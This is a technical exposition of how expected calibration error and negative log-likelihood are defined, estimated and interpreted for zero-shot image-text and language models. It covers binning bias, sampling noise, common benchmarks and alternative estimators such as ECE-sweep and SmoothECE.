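# Expected Calibration Error and Negative Log-Likelihood as Measures of Reliability for Zero-Shot Vision and Language Models

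## Zero-shot prediction and why its probabilities are tested

Expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL) measure how well a model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. ECE is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which researchers estimate by grouping predictions of similar confidence. NLL is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better for both. Papers on large image and language models often report one or the other for tasks on which the model was not trained. Whether a good score is evidence that the model is reliable on those tasks depends a good deal on where the probabilities come from.

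### Pretraining and zero-shot use

The older way to build a program that sorts satellite photographs by land use, for example, is to train a model on thousands of labelled photographs. Much current work starts instead from a foundation model, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as a large neural network pretrained on massive and varied data and then adapted to many uses. Adapting it can still mean further training on labelled examples of the task, called fine-tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, says that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. A set that large is hard to collect for many tasks, such as critiquing a short story.

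In zero-shot use, the user describes the task, and the model answers with no training on labelled examples of that task and no worked examples in the prompt. If the prompt includes a few worked examples, the use is called few-shot. In computer vision, "zero-shot" usually meant recognising categories absent from the training labels, until *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) extended the term to whole datasets that a model had not trained on.

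"Zero-shot" means only that the user supplies no labelled examples of the task. The model's web pretraining data may still include many captioned photographs of food and few of particular aircraft. Radford and colleagues' zero-shot model beat a simple classifier trained on the task's own labels by more than 20 percentage points on car models and on food, but lost to it by more than 10 on flowers and on aircraft. They suspect that uneven coverage of this kind explains most of this variation.

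A base language model is trained only to predict text, while a post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve tasks. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning on human feedback particularly improves zero-shot ability, which is one reason most people use post-trained models. The further training also changes the model's probabilities.

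### Logits, softmax and confidence

CLIP, a contrastive image-text model built by Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, scores how well an image and a caption match. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. Training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet made the two lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones.

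To classify a photograph, the user writes one caption per candidate: "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a wolf", "A photo of a cat". For each caption the model computes a similarity to the photograph and multiplies it by a constant fixed during pretraining. The result is that caption's logit, a raw score. Suppose the three logits are 24, 22 and 19. The softmax function turns a list of *K* logits *z* into probabilities that sum to one:

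$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here the model gives probabilities of 88% for dog, 12% for wolf and under 1% for cat. Its answer is "dog", and its confidence, the probability of the top-ranked answer, is 88%.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number does change them. Halving the logits to 12, 11 and 9.5, for example, changes the probabilities to 69%, 25% and 6%. The answer is still "dog", so accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence has dropped by 19 percentage points. The probabilities also cover only the captions on the list, so a model shown a fox will still divide 100% among dog, wolf and cat.

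A language model does something similar with pieces of text (tokens) in place of captions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions with options marked A to D and a prompt that ended in "Answer:". They read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and took the highest as the prediction. If the four logits were 2, 1, 0 and 0, a softmax over those options would give 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Real cases can be far more lopsided. Asked how many chromosomes a human somatic cell contains, GPT-3 put 97.5% on 23, which is the number of pairs; the answer is 46. (That prompt did include worked examples.)

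### The benchmarks

Studies in this literature often use the same few public test sets. Several are variants of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images. The variants use different images of the same classes, or of 200 of them. They test a model under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train or adjust the model and the data it is tested on.

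- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newer photographs. Its makers, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, so the shift is about as mild as a shift can be.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes: paintings, cartoons, origami, tattoos, toys. It comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has sketches for all 1,000 classes, over 50,000 of them by the count in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).
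- ImageNet-A has 7,500 real photographs that defeated a standard classifier, ResNet-50. As *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains, its makers also threw out any picture for which ResNet-50 gave the correct class more than 15%. The selection therefore works against good probabilities as well as right answers, at least for models that resemble ResNet-50.
- ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced, applies artificial damage to the ImageNet test photographs. *RobustART* (2021) lists 15 types, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity.
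- EuroSAT consists of 27,000 satellite images in 10 classes of land use and land cover, from Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*.
- DTD, the Describable Textures Dataset, pairs pictures of surfaces with adjectives from a list of 47, as *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) sets out. *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (2015) gives its size as 5,640 images.
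- MMLU is the four-option test by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from practice exams.
- TriviaQA, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,000 questions and answers written by trivia enthusiasts. There are no options to choose from, so it is less obvious which probability to read off.

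### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose two models each label 1,000 pictures and get 900 right. The first gives every answer 90% confidence. The second gives 99% confidence to 800 answers, of which 8 are wrong, and 54% to the other 200, of which 92 are wrong. A person has time to check 200 pictures. With the second model, the person can check the 200 low-confidence answers, which leaves 8 errors among the other 800. With the first, every answer has the same confidence, so the person checks 200 at random and leaves about 80 errors. Selective prediction means accepting a model's answer only above some confidence, and otherwise abstaining or asking a person. Its value depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which accuracy does not measure.

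A third model might get the same 900 answers right but assign 99% confidence to all 1,000. It is badly overconfident, because its user would expect 10 errors and get 100. The first two models are calibrated, meaning that their answers at each confidence level are right as often as that confidence implies.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of decisions that depend on a model's confidence. If a car's pedestrian detector is unsure, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake, and an automated diagnosis with low confidence should go to a doctor. The paper also showed that a more accurate network does not necessarily have more reliable confidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small web images, the average confidence of a 5-layer network designed in 1998 closely matched its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network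 was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model or its outputs using unlabelled images as they arrive, can worsen calibration without changing accuracy. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied four such methods to CLIP on ImageNet-A and examined only the images whose top answer stayed the same, which were 61% to 90% of the set depending on the method. Accuracy on these images was therefore unchanged, but mean confidence rose by 9 to 30 percentage points and ECE by 9 to 20.

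### Why zero-shot use makes the problem harder

An ordinary classifier trains on labelled examples of its task, which raises the probability of the right label and so fits the probabilities to the task, if imperfectly. Zero-shot use has no such step. CLIP learns to score captions by picking out true image-caption pairs in batches of 32,768, and a base language model learns its probabilities by predicting the next token of web text. Neither procedure guarantees that answers given a probability of 88% will be right 88% of the time when the user chooses the options, such as three captions for an image. The probabilities may be that accurate, but this has to be measured.

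Zero-shot probabilities also depend on the user's wording. Radford and colleagues found that replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and that combining 80 different templates added another 3.5. Because changing the wording changes the logits, a model and a dataset determine a single set of zero-shot probabilities only once the text is fixed.

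Guo and colleagues note that the standard methods for correcting poor calibration need a held-out set of labelled examples, and that they assume this set comes from the same distribution as the test data. Computing ECE or NLL also requires labels. People often use zero-shot prediction because they have no labels, so they can't check the probabilities or correct them in the standard way, and have to rely on scores that others have measured on other benchmarks.

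Such scores may not carry over. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, to correct each model's general over- or underconfidence. Calibration error still rose for every model under distribution shift. Zero-shot scores also differ a lot between datasets. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP has an ECE of 2.09 percentage points on a subset of ImageNet's classes and 9.12 on a subset of EuroSAT's. Low accuracy does not reliably indicate high calibration error. CLIP was right only 35.9% of the time on aircraft models, compared with 63.8% on EuroSAT, yet its ECE on aircraft was lower, at 6.55.

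When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MMLU benchmark, they found that GPT-3's average zero-shot confidence on a subject could differ from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Across subjects, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.63. With worked examples in the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.81 and the largest gap shrank to 14 points, so at least for this model, calibration was worse in the zero-shot setting. GPT-3 is a 2020 base model, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

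### Reliability in Plex and after

Much of the practice of treating these scores as signs of reliability goes back to *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a large study from Google and Oxford. They borrowed the term from reliability engineering and defined it as "the ability for a model to work consistently across real-world settings". On their account, a reliable model does three things well at once, without customization for each task: it represents its own uncertainty, generalizes robustly to new scenarios, and adapts efficiently to new data.

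Tran and colleagues grouped ECE under uncertainty, with selective prediction and open set recognition (detecting inputs from classes outside the training set). They grouped log-likelihood, which is NLL with the sign reversed, under robust generalization, with accuracy. The two categories overlap, since they computed ECE on shifted data too, and log-likelihood depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether it is right. Still, they had some evidence for treating calibration separately. Performance on most kinds of task closely tracked the pretraining loss. The exceptions were calibration error and a related measure of whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

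The study used 10 types of task over 40 datasets, and its overall score for image models averaged 139 separate results, so neither ECE nor negative log-likelihood was meant to define reliability alone. Later papers have widened the concept further. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. ECE is one of its twelve metrics, under predictability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires a claim of reliability to have a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. It lists miscalibration as one of many faults at the technical component level, the lowest of its four levels.

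Plex also mostly tested fine-tuned models rather than zero-shot prediction. Its models were pretrained, fine-tuned on a dataset's training split, and then evaluated, so a model tested on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A had already trained on ImageNet's labels. Plex uses the term "zero-shot" for only one experiment, on open set recognition, where the score was a distance between internal representations and involved no class probabilities. According to a footnote, measuring predictive performance on entirely new classes would require an open-vocabulary model such as CLIP.

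Applying the Plex measures to zero-shot models is therefore an extension, and part of the original design no longer applies. Tran and colleagues could compare a model's scores on the data it was trained for with its scores on shifted data. For CLIP on EuroSAT, there are no scores of the first kind. Every benchmark differs from the pretraining data to some degree, and usually nobody has measured how much.

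## Expected calibration error and how it is estimated

A rain forecast has two possible outcomes, so a single probability describes it fully. A model that chooses among several captions or answers gives a probability to each. Researchers use three definitions of calibration, which differ in which of those probabilities have to match how often the outcomes occur. The usual form of ECE tests only the probability of the top-ranked answer.

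### Full, class-wise and top-label calibration

Let $f(X)$ be the list of probabilities that a model gives to the options for an input $X$, and let $Y$ be the correct option. Full calibration, which some papers call strong or joint calibration, concerns the whole list. Among all inputs that get the same list $p$, each option $k$ has to be correct with frequency $p_k$:

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = p) = p_k \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } p$$

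Of the photographs that get 60% dog, 30% wolf and 10% cat, 60% must show dogs, 30% wolves and 10% cats.

Class-wise calibration takes one option at a time:

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X)_k = q) = q \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } q$$

Of the photographs the model gives a 30% probability of showing a wolf, 30% must show wolves, regardless of the probabilities it gives to dog and cat. This condition is weaker because it groups photographs with different probabilities for the other animals, and errors within the group can cancel.

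For top-label calibration, let $C$ be the model's confidence and let $A$ be 1 if its top-ranked answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The condition is

$$P(A = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

A model can meet this condition and still assign badly wrong probabilities to the other classes. If the photographs given 60% dog, 30% wolf and 10% cat show dogs 60% of the time and cats 40%, the confidence of 60% is correct, but the other two probabilities are not. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a medical example in which a system reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something from a long list of other conditions. The doctor will want the 10% to be accurate as well as the 50%.

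The choice of definition can change a result substantially. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the accuracy found at similar probabilities on held-out data. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015 (78%). When the error was computed separately for each class and then averaged, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181 (19%). Some of the per-class error is probably noise, since ImageNet has about 50 test images per class. Averaging over every probability in the list dilutes the error, because with 1,000 classes nearly all the probabilities are tiny and have tiny errors. Nixon and colleagues suggest that one can leave out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

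### From the definition to a number

ECE is the average distance between confidence and the accuracy at that confidence. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the standard form for two outcomes, which carries over directly to top-label calibration:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert P(A = 1 \mid C) - C \rvert\,\big]$$

This is a property of the model and of the whole population of inputs it might meet. A test set can't reveal it exactly. Most confidence values, such as 0.8137, occur only once in a test set, and a single answer is either right or wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width, $B_1$ to $B_M$, and compare the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence in it:

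$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big\lvert \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \big\rvert$$

Here is the calculation for 100 answers that fall into three bins.

| Mean confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | +0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.015 |
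| 0.45 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.020 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the top two bins, where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident in the bottom one.

A reliability diagram plots the same rows as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. An overconfident bin appears below that line and an underconfident bin above it. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so the 20 answers at 0.45 look as important as the 50 at 0.95. Maximum calibration error is the largest of these distances, which in this example is 0.10 and comes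 from the smallest bin.

The model's average confidence is 0.79 and its accuracy is 0.75, so overall it is overconfident by 0.04. ECE is twice that because it averages the absolute gap in each bin, so underconfident bins can't offset overconfident ones. Overconfident and underconfident answers can still offset each other within a bin, so the same answers can give a different ECE when they are binned differently. Merging the last two bins gives a bin of 50 answers with a mean confidence of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.64. Its gap is 0.01, and ECE drops to 0.05. With a single bin for all 100 answers, ECE would be 0.04.

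ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which matters when the data change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes an image model, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, that was underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most models grow more overconfident as images get more corrupted. In this model, that shift at first offset the underconfidence, so its ECE improved on corrupted images even though it had no special ability to judge them. Its training included label smoothing, which lowers confidence overall by mixing a little probability for every class into the training labels. Temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary photographs, removed the model's advantage on corrupted images.

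### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Binning is more than a century old. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace reliability diagrams to tables of binned rain forecasts that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. In 1973, Allan Murphy split a score for probability forecasts into parts, including a calibration term, and in 1977 he and Robert Winkler studied the reliability of forecasters' subjective rain probabilities. Philip Dawid's 1982 paper "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian" addressed calibration in statistics.

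Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the name "expected calibration error" to machine learning in 2015. According to Nixon and colleagues, the 2015 paper left open how to form the bins and how to handle more than two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used equal-width bins and only the top-ranked class, and most later papers did the same. By 2022, when Roelofs, Cain and colleagues published *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, the most popular version used fifteen equal-width bins. They prefer "estimated" to "expected" in the name because the binned figure isn't a true expectation.

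*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major calibration metrics, and about ten new ones have appeared each year since Guo and colleagues' paper. Many of them address one of two faults in the binned estimate, one that raises it and one that lowers it.

### Errors that binning hides

Merging two bins lowered ECE in the example because an overconfident group and an underconfident group cancelled. The same can happen inside any bin wide enough to hold both. For a bin $B$, the triangle inequality gives

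$$\big\lvert \mathbb{E}[A - C \mid C \in B] \big\rvert \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert P(A=1 \mid C) - C \rvert \;\big|\; C \in B\,\big]$$

The left side is the gap that binning measures with unlimited data, and the right side is the true average gap in that bin. Summing over the bins shows that binned ECE never exceeds the true ECE. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines. Kumar and colleagues also proved that for any set of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

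That case is artificial, so they also tested a real classifier, VGG16, on ImageNet. After recalibrating it, they measured its calibration error on 25,000 images using different numbers of bins. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least doubled with more bins. Their main measure is the square root of the average squared gap, but the result also held for ECE. This is unsurprising for recalibrated models, because a smooth correction removes the broad trend and can leave smaller errors of both signs.

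With unlimited test data, the answer would be to keep adding bins.

### Gaps that small samples create

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 0.7 is tested on 500 questions, divided equally among 15 bins, about 33 to a bin. The accuracy in each bin will vary around 0.7 by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 33.3}$, or about 0.079. ECE averages the absolute deviations, so those above and below 0.7 don't cancel. For a normal distribution, the mean absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The model's expected measured ECE is therefore about 0.063, though its true ECE is zero.

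In general, with $M$ equally filled bins, $n$ questions and an accuracy near $p$, a perfectly calibrated model scores about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 10,000 questions, this is about 0.014. The table gives the formula's values for some common zero-shot test sets at full size, again with 15 bins and confidences near 0.7.

| Test set | Size | Score of a perfectly calibrated model |
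|---|---|---|
| One MMLU subject (average) | 279 | 0.085 |
| DTD | 5,640 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 0.016 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 15,908 | 0.011 |
| EuroSAT | 27,000 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.006 |

Under these assumptions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 on DTD, and an ECE of 0.08 on a single MMLU subject is very little evidence about calibration. The ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model is higher when a paper tests on only part of a set, and lower when the model is more confident. For 500 questions, it is 0.030 at a confidence of 0.95, instead of 0.063. For the 100 answers in the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would score about 0.05 on average, compared with the measured 0.08.

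Sampling noise biases a bin's measured gap upward by a large amount only when the true gap is small compared with the noise, so one can't simply subtract the floor. If the true gap is 0.20, noise will push the measured gap up about as often as down, and taking the absolute value changes almost nothing. The bias therefore mainly affects well-calibrated models, making them look more like poorly calibrated ones than they are.

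Roelofs and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten real image classifiers, generated artificial test sets from those curves, and compared the estimates with the true error, which they could compute exactly. The bias grew as true calibration error shrank. They also tested how much data one needs to tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. These figures use squared gaps and an artificial spread of confidences, so they are rough guides for ECE on a given benchmark.

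### How many bins

More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a version with squared gaps, that the noise bias vanishes in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of examples. It cites a proposal by Futami and Fujisawa to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size. By that rule, if the constant of proportionality were one, a test with 500 questions would need about 8 bins and one with 10,000 about 22, so the usual 15 would be too many for the smaller test and somewhat too few for the larger.

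The number of bins used to estimate ECE can reverse a finding. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* plots ECE against classification error for BiT, a family of image models that vary in size and pretraining. After temperature scaling, the points lie close to a straight line, but the number of bins determines whether the line slopes up or down, and therefore whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated.

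They explain the reversal with a formula for the noise bias. For tractability it concerns the squared gap in a bin. If bin $i$ holds $n_i$ examples, the expected squared gap exceeds the true one by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\Big(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C, A]\Big)$$

with all three terms computed within the bin. $\mathrm{Var}[A]$ is the variance of being right or wrong, which is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for a bin with accuracy $\alpha$. It is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. $\mathrm{Var}[C]$ is the spread of confidences inside the bin and is small when the bin is narrow. The covariance is positive when right answers in the bin have higher confidence than wrong ones, and it reduces the bias. For models that are right more than half the time, better accuracy therefore tends to mean less bias. Adding bins makes each $n_i$ smaller, which inflates the scores of less accurate models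 most and tilts the line towards "less accurate, worse calibrated".

This can affect comparisons of zero-shot models, because the models often span a wide range of accuracies. The study recommends looking at ECE and classification error together. Different versions of ECE changed the ranking of some models but rarely changed which models were unbeaten on both measures at once.

The same study used 100 bins and 40,000 ImageNet images, or 400 images per bin. A perfectly calibrated model with 90% confidence throughout would score about 0.012 here because of sampling noise. One of the smaller BiT models scored 0.0185 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. The researchers took the similar scores as evidence that the amount of pretraining data doesn't affect calibration. They may well be right, but noise could account for much of each score and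 add a similar amount to both, which would make a small real difference hard to see.

ECE is harder to estimate when a language model states its confidence as a number. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU with a scale from 0 to 100, and most answers clustered on a few round values such as 90, 95 and 100. ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 bins and 20, because a small shift in a boundary moves a whole cluster from one bin to the next. Each value can sensibly be given its own bin in such cases. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend this for forecasters who only use multiples of 10%, and it removes the cancellation problem because every answer in a bin then has the same confidence.

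### Repairs to the estimator

**Equal-mass bins.** Modern classifiers are often very confident, so with equal-width bins, the top one or two hold most of the predictions and the rest hold only a few each. Equal-mass bins set the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, this reduced bias for every binned estimator they tried. Nixon and colleagues ranked several recalibration methods using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, so even with equal-mass bins the rankings still varied considerably with the number of bins. Equal-mass bins also don't remove sampling noise; the calculation for 500 questions already assumed them.

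**Debiasing.** Kumar and colleagues took up an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected noise from each squared gap:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[\big(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\big)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}_m(1-\mathrm{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

For the calibrated model with 33 questions per bin, the average squared gap and the subtracted term both average about 0.0063, so the expected result is zero, the correct value. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the number of examples needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. The absolute gaps in ECE have no such simple formula, so they simulate the noise with a normal distribution and subtract its estimated effect, a method they call heuristic. On ImageNet, this method came much closer than the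 ordinary estimate to the value on the full evaluation set, especially with many bins or few images. Debiasing does not fix cancellation, because it corrects the estimate of the binned error, not the difference between the binned error and the true error.

**ECE-sweep**, proposed by Roelofs and colleagues, uses the data to set the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin, which suggests that the bins have become too small and noisy. It then uses the last number of bins before the fall. In simulations of realistic models, ECE-sweep had a lower average absolute bias than the debiased estimator (0.35 against 0.50), but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues also checked which recalibration method each measure would select for ten classifiers.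 ECE-sweep agreed with their best estimate of the correct choice for seven classifiers, and ordinary binned ECE agreed for three.

ECE-sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and the test by Roelofs and colleagues somewhat favoured it because all the curves they fitted to the classifiers rise by construction. They argue for the assumption in the case of models trained by maximum likelihood and tested on data like the training data, so it may not hold for a zero-shot model. If such a model is less accurate at 95% confidence than at 85% on an unfamiliar task, ECE-sweep may stop at too few bins to show the drop. Researchers already use ECE-sweep on language models, as in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), so it would be worth checking the reliability diagram as well.

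**SmoothECE.** A tiny change to a model's probabilities can change its ECE by a large amount, even with unlimited data and no bins. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. If the confidence of each right answer rises to 0.7001 and that of each wrong answer falls to 0.6999, ECE jumps to 0.42, because every answer at 0.7001 is right (a gap of about 0.3) and every answer at 0.6999 is wrong (a gap of about 0.7). Binned ECE makes the same jump if a bin boundary lies at 0.7, as it does with 10 equal-width bins. With 15 equal-width bins, both values fall in the same bin and ECE stays near zero.

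Błasiok and Nakkiran remove this jump by replacing bins with a weighted average. At each point $t$ on the confidence scale they average the differences between outcome and confidence, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to $t$. The weights $K_\sigma$ follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \big\lvert\, \mathbb{E}\big[K_\sigma(t, C)\,(A - C)\big] \,\big\rvert \, dt$$

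A wider curve never gives a larger error. There is therefore exactly one width at which the error equals the width, and SmoothECE is the error at that point, so the user has nothing to set. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that it is tied to the distance to calibration $d$, which is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d \;\le\; \mathrm{smECE} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}$$

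In the example, moving every confidence back to 0.7 is a change of 0.0001, so SmoothECE can be at most 0.02.

Some researchers fix the width instead. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, uses a width of 0.05 so that the results resemble those from bins 0.05 wide. Fixing the width weakens the guarantee, because a score of zero would allow a distance to calibration of up to 0.05.

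It isn't clear how often the discontinuity causes trouble in practice. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically where the jumps occur and built a continuous version of ECE by smoothing the logits. In their initial experiments on pretrained image classifiers, binned ECE closely tracked the continuous version. That is evidence about ordinary classifiers, whose confidences don't happen to separate right answers from wrong ones by a tiny margin. Someone who optimises a model directly for ECE has less reason to rely on this result.

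**Kernel methods and fitted curves.** Smoothing doesn't guarantee a better estimate. When Roelofs and colleagues tried an earlier smoothed estimator on realistic confidences, it had far more bias than any of the binned ones, apparently because its settings suited the artificial data its inventors had tested it on. Choosing the width of a kernel, the function that sets the weights, poses the same problem as choosing the width of a bin. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) avoids the choice by plotting cumulative differences between predictions and outcomes.

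*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a classifier trained to predict whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each prediction. This is enough to estimate ECE because the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy equals the signed gap multiplied by its sign, and the test labels already give an unbiased estimate of the signed gap. Mistakes about the sign are most likely where the gap is small, and there they have little effect on the estimate. The method extends to full calibration, where binning is impractical with more than a few classes, but the classifier needs labelled training examples separate from the test set.

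Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, also target full calibration, with a kernel method meant for ranking models. They object that ECE depends on how a model's predictions are spread. For example, two models might both be overconfident by 0.10 at a confidence of 0.9 and exactly right at 0.6. If one gives 0.9 to 80% of its answers and 0.6 to the rest, while the other gives 0.9 to only 20%, their ECEs are 0.08 and 0.02. Conditional kernel calibration error, the measure they propose, is less sensitive to that spread and gave more consistent rankings in their experiments. ECE's dependence on the spread is appropriate when the model will be used on the same kind of data as the test set, because poorly calibrated predictions will then occur as often as they did in the test. The objection matters more when predicting behaviour on other data, where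 the spread will differ.

### Why researchers still use ECE

ECE is easy to interpret, since a value of 0.08 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. The kernel measure of Moskvichev and Sejdinovic is a squared distance between operators, so it is hard to tell at a glance whether 0.08 is a good value. Błasiok and Nakkiran suspect that binned ECE is still used partly because it can be seen in a reliability diagram, and they designed SmoothECE so that it can be seen in one too.

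ECE also measures calibration alone. Scores such as NLL mix calibration with how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, so a change in the score doesn't show which has changed. But because ECE ignores everything except calibration, even a model that gives every answer the same probability can score zero. SmoothECE has the same limit. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that SmoothECE's plots make two recalibration methods hard to compare because they don't show sharpness, which concerns how informative the probabilities are.

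Despite its faults, the estimator can detect large calibration errors on large test sets. With 15 bins and 27,000 images, noise can't produce an ECE of 0.10, and cancellation within bins can only make the estimate too low. The estimate is less reliable for differences of one or two percentage points, small test sets, and recalibrated models.

### What to state with an ECE

A reader can judge an ECE only with some further information, most of which takes a line or two to give:

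- **Which probabilities it covers.** This means top-label or class-wise, and absolute or squared gaps. For a zero-shot model it also means the exact prompt and the list of options, since both affect the probabilities.
- **The number of test examples, the number of bins and how the bins were formed.** Results with two or three different numbers of bins are better still, because they show whether the ranking of the models holds.
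- **The score that perfect calibration would get.** One can keep the model's actual confidences, mark each answer right or wrong at random with those probabilities, compute ECE, and repeat this many times. Lane describes a closely related procedure under the name consistency resampling. If the measured ECE lies within the range of the simulated ones, the test hasn't detected any miscalibration.
- **An interval.** Bootstrapping, which recomputes ECE on random resamples of the test set, shows how much the estimate varies. It doesn't reveal bias, so it can't replace the previous item.
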